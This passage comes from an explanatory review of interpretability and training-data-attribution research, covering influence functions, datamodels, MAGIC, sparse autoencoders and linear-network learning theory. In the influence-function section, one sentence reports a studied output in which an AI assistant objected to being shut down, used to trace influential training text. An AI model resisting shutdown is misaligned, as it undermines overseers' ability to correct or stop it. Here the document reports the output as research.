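|)) | in-distribution | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
|)((( | in-distribution | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
|)( | OOD | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

A sign-matching head favours violations only if the last parenthesis is itself a violation. Every out-of-distribution string ends at height zero, so its last parenthesis is not a violation and the head should favour the non-violating positions. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

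Finding one of these hierarchical heads was good evidence that a network would reject most held-out strings. Li and colleagues used in-distribution strings to look for the heads in two- and three-layer networks. Of the networks where they found one, 96% rejected more than half of the held-out strings. Finding no such head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that rejected most held-out strings lacked one.

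The researchers also compared this guide with knowledge of how each network was trained. They fitted predictors on 150 of the networks and tested them on the other 120. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictors based on the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, those based on five simple statistics of attention scored 0.88, and those based on depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95. But the internals predicted better than the training settings when the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the networks used for fitting. In that test, the hierarchical head scored 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75, while the training settings scored 0.54.

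A second experiment used 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the main auxiliary is "does". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the question starts, reliably give more than 20% of their attention to the main auxiliary. Of the networks with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on out-of-distribution sentences, and 85% of the networks that favoured this rule had such a head. Finding this link in a second task makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of parentheses.

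### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

Hierarchical heads that were sign-matching on the OOD strings suppressed the Nested rule, even though they indicated its presence. Li and colleagues found this by flattening the attention of every head, so that each position received the same amount, and testing the networks again. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting the OOD strings. Networks whose heads detected violations on those strings became worse at rejecting them, as expected if those heads helped carry out the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

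The reversal appears when the researchers sort heads by their behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. When they sorted heads by behaviour on in-distribution strings, which is the version that permits prediction, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. Some heads change type between the two sets of strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on in-distribution strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings, so a correct in-distribution description of such a head would be wrong for OOD strings.

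Flattening attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects in and out of distribution were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested the ablations only on familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered. The networks may contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but fail on others. Whether or not they do, an ablation that changes nothing in-distribution is weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

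In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads neither produced the rule nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that the reversal can happen. They compare their method to genetics studies that link red hair to a different response to painkillers, since a trait can be a reliable sign of something it does not cause. But establishing such a correlation requires many networks whose OOD behaviour is already known. Nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of a large commercial model, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may be hard to apply to such models.

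### Predicting whether a language model is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal mechanisms in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tried to predict whether the model's answer to each input was correct.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Ann and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a drink to", which the model should complete with the name that occurs only once. Earlier interpretability work had found that language models compute an intermediate variable here, the position of the correct name (first or second). The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

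1. Using sentences that the model completes correctly, find the directions in its activations that carry this variable.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and copy the activity along those directions into its run on an old sentence with other names.
3. See whether the model now picks the name in the position that was copied over. Repeat this with several old sentences, and take the success rate as the estimated chance that the answer to the new sentence is right.

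If the copied activity does not affect the answer as expected, the model probably did not compute the variable properly for the new sentence, and its answer is less trustworthy.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers, and with a simple classifier trained on activations at the last word of the prompt. They created ten OOD conditions by changing details that should not affect the task. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method in five of these conditions. AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

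| Task | Change | Model's confidence | Last-word classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name occurs once? | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? | unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
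| Withhold knowledge of Harry Potter | longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten conditions, and on average it scored nearly 14% higher than earlier methods. Its advantage grew with the size of the change. In the city task, the prompt starts with two solved examples. When these examples were cities in Vietnam, confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. Using cities in Suriname instead made the model err more often, and the score for confidence fell to 0.74 while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

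Many features of the activations predicted whether the answer was correct on in-distribution inputs. Few still did after the inputs changed, and most of those also had a causal effect on the answer. For example, the last-word classifier scored 0.82 on the original name task but 0.44, worse than guessing, when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

This doesn't contradict the finding that heads can predict a rule without producing it, because the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to predict which rule a network would apply to a whole class of inputs. Huang and colleagues ran the model on each new input and inspected its activations, so their method can flag an answer that is probably wrong but can't identify in advance the kinds of input on which the model will fail.

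The method also needs a description of how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to law, the researchers had only a rough account of how the model chooses among options, and the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better than their method did in-distribution. Some features in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean changes that are irrelevant to the task, and nobody outside the developer knows whether Llama's training data contained similar prompts.

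### When an explanation fits only the inputs used to find it

To understand an attention head, researchers often simplify its activations and interpret the simplified version. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this method by putting the simplified version back into the network and checking whether the network still behaved the same way.

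The researchers trained transformers to predict closing brackets in text with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost perfect on arrangements of brackets that had never occurred in training, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the networks by applying singular value decomposition to the activations that determine the second layer's attention, keeping only the directions along which these varied most over 1,000 training sequences. A simplified network with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its predictions differed considerably and were less accurate, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

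Friedman and colleagues also simplified the network by giving all attention to the single highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. This version matched the original on new arrangements but erred in the opposite direction on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. This simplification used no data, so dependence on the training data cannot fully explain why simplified versions differ from the original. Simplified versions of larger models trained on Java code were also less faithful to the originals on other programming languages than on Java. The gaps tended to be wider for predictions that require the precise use of one feature, such as matching brackets, than for those that draw on many local clues.

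Sparse autoencoders raise a similar concern, because they too learn from activations on a particular data set. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which autoencoders trained on general text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, instead describe the same work as finding a refusal feature in chats that failed to carry over to web text. In both accounts, the features researchers found depended on the data they used. Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

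Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and there are no other men. A neuron that is active for every doctor in these data is also active for every man, so "detects doctors" and "detects men" describe it equally well. The two descriptions have different implications for whether the model is biased, and only examples from outside the training data can distinguish between them. Explanations can therefore be underspecified just as networks can, because several descriptions of a part of a network can fit all the available data and disagree about other inputs.

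In other cases, descriptions of a network's features have remained accurate after a large change of input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the autoencoders using only text, yet some features also responded to matching images. For instance, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active for pictures of the bridge as well as for descriptions of it. However, this was one of several features that the researchers had picked because they were easy to interpret, and the researchers say that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features capture what the model computes.

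Most researchers who raise these problems do not conclude that interpretability is hopeless. Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, yet meets all three standards. Li and colleagues would put more weight on prediction and accept an explanation that correctly predicts behaviour on unseen inputs even if ablation does not confirm it. Both proposals require researchers to think of inputs unlike those used to build the explanation, and then test the explanation on them.

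A more ambitious aim is to show that a network contains no mechanism that would produce some unwanted behaviour on any input. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this would require dividing the network into parts without leaving anything out, which current methods can't do for large models. Researchers have used their understanding of a one-layer transformer's internals to prove a lower limit on its accuracy on an artificial task, though with great difficulty.

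## Which training examples produced a given behaviour?

Researchers in training data attribution look for the training examples that led a network to give a particular answer, whereas interpretability researchers look for the mechanism behind it. Attribution researchers usually define an example's contribution counterfactually, as how the model's behaviour would differ if it had been trained on the same data without that example.

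The direct way to measure a training example's contribution to a behaviour is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing that example, training the model again and measuring how the behaviour changes. Testing a million examples this way takes a million training runs. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, removing any one of them also hardly matters, so each gets a contribution near zero even though the model learned the fact from them collectively.

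### The influence function

Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation, as Grosse and colleagues present it, assumes that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$, the slope must again be zero:

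$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Solving for $d\theta/d\epsilon$, and multiplying by the slope of whatever output $f$ one wants to explain, gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

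$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative slope $-\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a movement, which is large in directions where the overall loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying this movement by the slope $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ gives the change in the output. Each example has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$ and changes $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/N$.

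We can check the method on a model with one parameter. Suppose the data are 2, 4 and 9, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ on each data point $z$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 5. The slope of the loss on 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, the second derivative of the average loss is 1, and $f$ is $\theta$ itself, with slope 1. The influence of 9 is therefore 4, and removing it should change the estimate by $-4/3$, from 5 to 3.67. The true mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The approximation underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss on all three numbers, and removing one number removes a third of that curvature. With a million numbers, the same error would be about one part in a million of the change.

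Influence functions cannot be computed from the training data alone, because every term in the formula is evaluated at the trained weights.

### Influence in large language models

A model with $D$ weights has a Hessian with $D^2$ entries, which is too many to store when $D$ is in the billions. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the slopes at its outputs. They also used damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction to keep the inverse finite where the loss is flat. (A Bayesian variant that Wang and Murfet cite averages over many nearby settings of the weights.) Before this, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to had about 300 million parameters.

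The researchers compared four models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million training passages for most of their experiments. In the smallest model, the influential passages often just shared words with the model's output, whereas in the largest they shared its theme. In one output, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages contained phrases like "continue existing" in unrelated contexts. For the largest, they included a scene from a novel about a spaceship's computer whose crew is about to leave it, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers also looked for passages that influenced the completion of a search algorithm whose variables they had renamed A, B, C and D. A top passage for the smallest model just repeated such letters, while one for the largest was the same algorithm in another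 programming language.

In larger models, training text in one language also had more influence on queries in another. The researchers translated two of their English queries into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the English passages ranked highest for the original queries influenced the translated ones. This influence was almost zero in the smallest model and grew with model size.

Scores followed a power law, with a few high-scoring passages and a long tail of lower-scoring ones. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. No single passage dominated. A score of 1 would mean one more copy of the passage multiplies the probability of the output by about 2.7, but scores above 0.1 were rare.

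Anthropic uses these patterns to test whether models splice together memorised text. If they did, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the output. Grosse and colleagues found this only for outputs such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where the top passages contained the quotation itself. This shows that the method can detect copying, though the researchers note that it could still miss subtler memorisation.

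Attribution also revealed an unexpected limit on generalisation. After noticing a pattern in the top passages, the researchers wrote artificial ones about the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Passages that described the office before giving the name strongly influenced the model's prediction of the name, even when reworded. Passages that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them did not change it, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Reversing the order of English sentences and their Mandarin translations similarly reduced influence. These estimates cover only small changes, so a full training run might still teach a model to use the reversed order.

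### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to ask whether language models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and chose 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple linear equations. Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

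They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The absence of answers from the sample does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but not among the most influential ones. Documents that demonstrate a method did rank highly. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that explain, in code or mathematical notation, how to calculate a slope. The same was true of 16 questions for the smaller model.

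The strongest evidence comes from comparing influence scores across questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, and the scores were clearly correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task. Scores for factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. Ruis and colleagues also found little correlation for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. But some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from how the model formats its steps.

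Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of looking up answers. They acknowledge that the models might instead rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them. This is hard to believe for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, but a sample cannot rule it out. In the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. This was surprising because a general procedure might be expected to draw on more documents. The researchers suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in training before a model memorises it, and that noise may also have contributed.

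Neither this study nor the one by Grosse and colleagues traced influence to fine-tuning examples, and both left out the attention-head weights.

### What do the scores estimate?

All these findings depend on the influence scores being meaningful, which researchers had already questioned. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimated influence with the effect of retraining. They began with networks trained to classify iris flowers, which were small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

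The correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds some curvature in every direction, and without it the Hessian had no inverse until the researchers added damping. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy, so there was no reliable standard for judging the estimates.

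An influence estimate and retraining can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. The earlier linear model with two training examples, which predicted −2 at (0,2,0), fits both examples perfectly, so the slope of the loss on each is zero, and the damped influence function gives both examples zero influence. But leaving out either example and retraining from zero weights changes the prediction to 0. The estimate of zero is correct for removing an example and continuing training from the final weights, which changes nothing because the model still fits the remaining example.

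Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call this difference the warm-start gap. It is one of five sources of disagreement they measured in neural networks. The second is damping, which in effect holds the weights near their current values. The third is stopping training early, which means that retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer. The last two are true errors, from the linear approximation and from approximately inverting the Hessian. In most networks these errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three gaps.

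Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use, it is which weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained weights and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's. In words: how would the model change if someone adjusted its fit to $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they are now? The answer is useful for finding mislabelled examples, for instance. But it describes what would change a behaviour now, which may differ from what produced the behaviour in the first place. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this quantity, and did not test how well the quantity itself reflects what happens in training.

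Direct tests on language models have given mixed results. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed the training documents with the highest influence and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and defining influence by changes in the weights, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

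### Learning from many retrained models

A more expensive approach is to retrain after all, but on random subsets instead of once for each missing example. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a method that trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each one's output on a chosen test input. It then fits a formula that predicts the output from the subset alone:

$$\hat f(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

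Here $S$ is the subset, $b$ is a constant and $c_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. For classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, these sums almost perfectly predicted the average output of 100 networks trained on a new subset. However, the new subsets were random ones of the same kind, so the test does not show whether the sums would still be accurate if someone removed, say, every photograph taken at night.

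Unlike influence functions, a datamodel never uses the networks' weights. However, it requires too many training runs to be practical for large language models. *TRAK* (2023) introduces a method that needs only a few trained models. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation, like the one behind the neural tangent kernel, in which the effect of removing an example is easy to calculate. To save memory, it stores a small random projection of each example's gradient. It worked for image classifiers and for language models such as BERT, but its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation holds.

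### Following a single training run

Random choices in training make attribution even harder. In one case in *f-INE* (2025), an example received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when a different shuffle put it later. Influence functions and TRAK also gave inconsistent scores across shuffles. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose estimating how the data affect the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Some examples drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing the average.

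*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The training data then determine the resulting model, so one can ask how a given example affected that particular model.

Methods of this kind follow an example's effect through the steps of training, which researchers call unrolling. Suppose the example $z$ takes part in step $s$ of a run of plain gradient descent, and let $\ell$ be the loss on a test input. Removing $z$ from that one step changes the final test loss by approximately

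$$\eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $\eta_t$ and $H_t$ are the learning rate and the Hessian at step $t$, and $\theta_T$ are the final weights. The rightmost factor is again the example's push. The product describes how later steps change its effect. In a direction with constant curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the shift by $1 - \eta h$.

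This also explains where the inverse Hessian comes from. If an extra example contributes the same gradient $g$ at every step, its total effect is $-\eta g\,[1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots]$, which equals $-g/h$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show more generally that influence functions are a limit of unrolling, without the usual assumption that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each training example's weight in the loss, by working backwards through the recorded training run. To test it, they removed random sets of examples, retrained with the same random choices and compared the actual change in output with the predicted one. When they removed 1% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier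 methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

These are by far the best results on this test, but predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the method is still a linear approximation around the original data set. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further output takes the same amount again. The training process must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have proportionally small effects, and many standard training recipes don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can fix this, but the method then can't account for the data used in those steps.

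Unrolling methods that use less compute have a more basic flaw, according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). These methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, a variant of Adam in which each step also depends on earlier ones. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between each version's estimates and the measured effect of leaving an example out of one step.

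| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct formula helped in every case, but higher learning rates still produced much worse estimates. Errors also grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Examples from early in a long run, when a network may be acquiring its basic features, are therefore the hardest to assess.

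### Do influential examples contain the relevant evidence?

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test for attribution methods. One compares a method's predictions with the behaviour of retrained models, as Ilyas and Engstrom did. The other checks whether the method ranks highly the examples known to support an answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined the two by using retraining to find which sentences a behaviour depended on, then checking whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highly.

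They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four points of English grammar, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text without any sentence showing that point. One point was reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". They kept the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then looked at the ten training sentences that most favoured the right version over the wrong one.

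In the largest model, the share of these sentences that showed the relevant point of grammar varied widely from point to point. With the best method, it was 86% for phrases such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for two other points and only 30% for reflexives, which a simple keyword search found every time. Most of the highly ranked sentences that didn't show the relevant point were still related to it in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". A sentence that lacks the target feature is therefore not necessarily a mistake by the attribution method.

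Results for facts were weaker. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one part. When the researchers removed the sentences that named both parts, along with many that named just one, and retrained the model, accuracy on facts well supported by the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This suggests a reason for the weaker results, since the model evidently got many of its answers from less direct clues or from sentences that the filter had missed. The study used a single random seed for each model, so some of these figures might change with another run.

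### From a list of examples to a rule

Attribution ranks training examples by their influence on one output, but researchers still have to work out what the influential examples have in common. In the parentheses task, it could rank training strings by how strongly they pushed a network towards accepting "())(". Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the network follows Equal-Count, because several rules might explain why the same strings matter. A description of influential examples can be underspecified, as can a description of a neuron.

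Comparing the rankings for many outputs gives better evidence. Ruis and colleagues found that the same documents mattered for problems with different numbers, which supports their argument that the model used a general procedure. If each problem had depended on its own set of documents, retrieval would have been the more natural explanation. These comparisons cover only the outputs that someone examined. Influence functions use the slope of an answer with respect to the weights, so one must run the network on a new input before explaining its answer.

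The choice of method can also affect the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of the data's influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. This matters in practice when the claim is about who should be paid for training data or whose data caused a harmful output.

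## How much of what a network learns can be calculated from its data?

Some theorists measure statistics of the data and calculate what a network will learn, and in what order, before training. Training data attribution, by contrast, starts with a trained network and works back to its examples. So far the theorists' calculations are exact only for simplified networks, and real networks follow the predictions to varying degrees.

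### Linear networks with a hidden layer

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear step between them. With one hidden layer, its output is $y = W_2 W_1 x$. This is always a linear function of the input, so the extra layer does not let the network represent anything new, but multiplying the two weight matrices changes how the network learns.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out the whole course of training for such a network. They assume that the input numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable. Everything the network can learn from the data is then in the input-output correlation matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into separate modes:

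$$\Sigma = \sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu^\top = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$$

Here $x_\mu$ and $y_\mu$ are the input and target of example $\mu$. Each mode links a pattern of inputs, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern of outputs, $u_\alpha$, and $s_\alpha$ measures how strong this link is in the data. If the weights start small and aligned with the modes, each mode develops independently of the others. Let $m$ be the strength with which the network currently represents a mode of strength $s$. During training,

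$$\tau \frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(s-m)$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Because $m$ is a product of weights from the two layers, it grows in proportion to its own size. It therefore stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Starting from $m_0$, it reaches half its final strength at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{m_0}-1\right)$, so the network learns stronger modes sooner.

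Suppose a network has to list the features of two birds, a canary and a robin. Both have wings, feathers and a beak, and both can fly. Only the canary is yellow, and only the robin has a red breast. If the inputs are (1,0) for the canary and (0,1) for the robin, the data contain two modes. The shared mode has strength 3 and gives the average of the two birds, which is 1 for each common feature and 0.5 for "yellow" and "red breast". The distinguishing mode has strength 1. It adds 0.5 to the feature that only the given bird has and subtracts 0.5 from the one that only the other bird has. The table shows the network's output for the canary when both modes start at 0.001.

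| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Shared mode learned | Distinguishing mode learned | "Wings" | "Yellow" | "Red breast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At time 2, the network has learned what the birds have in common but hardly distinguishes between them. With only one hidden neuron, it would never learn to distinguish them, because it could represent only one mode. Saxe and colleagues show that training would then have only one stable end point, at which the network has learned the strongest mode.

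The order in which the network learns the modes depends on its architecture and the loss as well as the data. Without a hidden layer, the equation for each mode becomes $\tau\, dm/dt = s - m$, and every mode, starting from zero, reaches half its strength at the same time, $0.69\tau$. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified version of language-model training and describes a reweighted loss under which all the modes develop simultaneously.

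Saxe and colleagues tested whether the formula holds without the special starting weights by simulating networks that started from small random ones. The networks had to learn 1,000 features of each of 32 items, generated from a branching family tree. The learning curves were close to the predicted ones, even in a network with a nonlinear activation function. Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

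### Predicting test error from the data's covariance

Linear networks can't learn curved functions, but kernel regression can, and the neural tangent kernel connects it to very wide networks. For a given data distribution, a kernel has a set of component functions, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the fewer examples kernel regression needs to learn that component. Once theorists know the eigenvalues and how much of each component the target function contains, they can calculate the average test error for any number of training examples. But finding the eigenvalues used to require computing similarities between many data points.

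Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replaced this computation with a formula. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks are of this type, but those of convolutional networks, which treat neighbouring pixels specially, are not. The method has four steps:

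1. Calculate the covariance of the inputs, and from it the main directions in which they vary and the variance $\gamma_i$ along each.
2. Take as components the products of certain polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, in these directions. If $\alpha_i$ is the degree in direction $i$ and $|\alpha|$ is the total degree, the eigenvalue is approximately $\lambda_\alpha = c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$. The constants $c$ come from the kernel's own formula.
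3. Use labelled examples to estimate how much of each polynomial the target contains.
4. Put these numbers into the existing equations for test error.

The number of examples kernel regression needs to learn a function depends on the data as well as on the function. For a Gaussian kernel of width 10, $c_\ell$ is proportional to $1/100^\ell$. If the data have a variance of 10 in one direction and 0.2 in another, the relative eigenvalues are 0.1 for a straight line along the first direction, 0.01 for a parabola along the first direction and 0.002 for a straight line along the second. Kernel regression therefore needs fewer examples to learn the parabola than to learn the straight line along the second direction.

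The formula accurately predicted how test error falls with more data on several image datasets, including ImageNet. Some targets were polynomials the researchers had chosen, and others were the real labels reduced to two classes. The "only raw data statistics" in the title include the labels, because the method needs the third step to predict the error on a real task.

Karkada and colleagues prove the formula only in limiting cases with Gaussian data, and treat it elsewhere as a guess to be tested. It fails when the kernel is too narrow or the data are too far from Gaussian, and for some kernels also when the data vary in only a few directions. It can fit more complex data sets better. It fit photographs best, handwritten digits less well, and tables of data worst.

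The predicted order also held for some networks that learn their own features, although kernel theory does not describe how such networks learn. When the researchers trained three-layer networks, each on a single polynomial, the training time was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_\alpha}$.

### Simple statistics first

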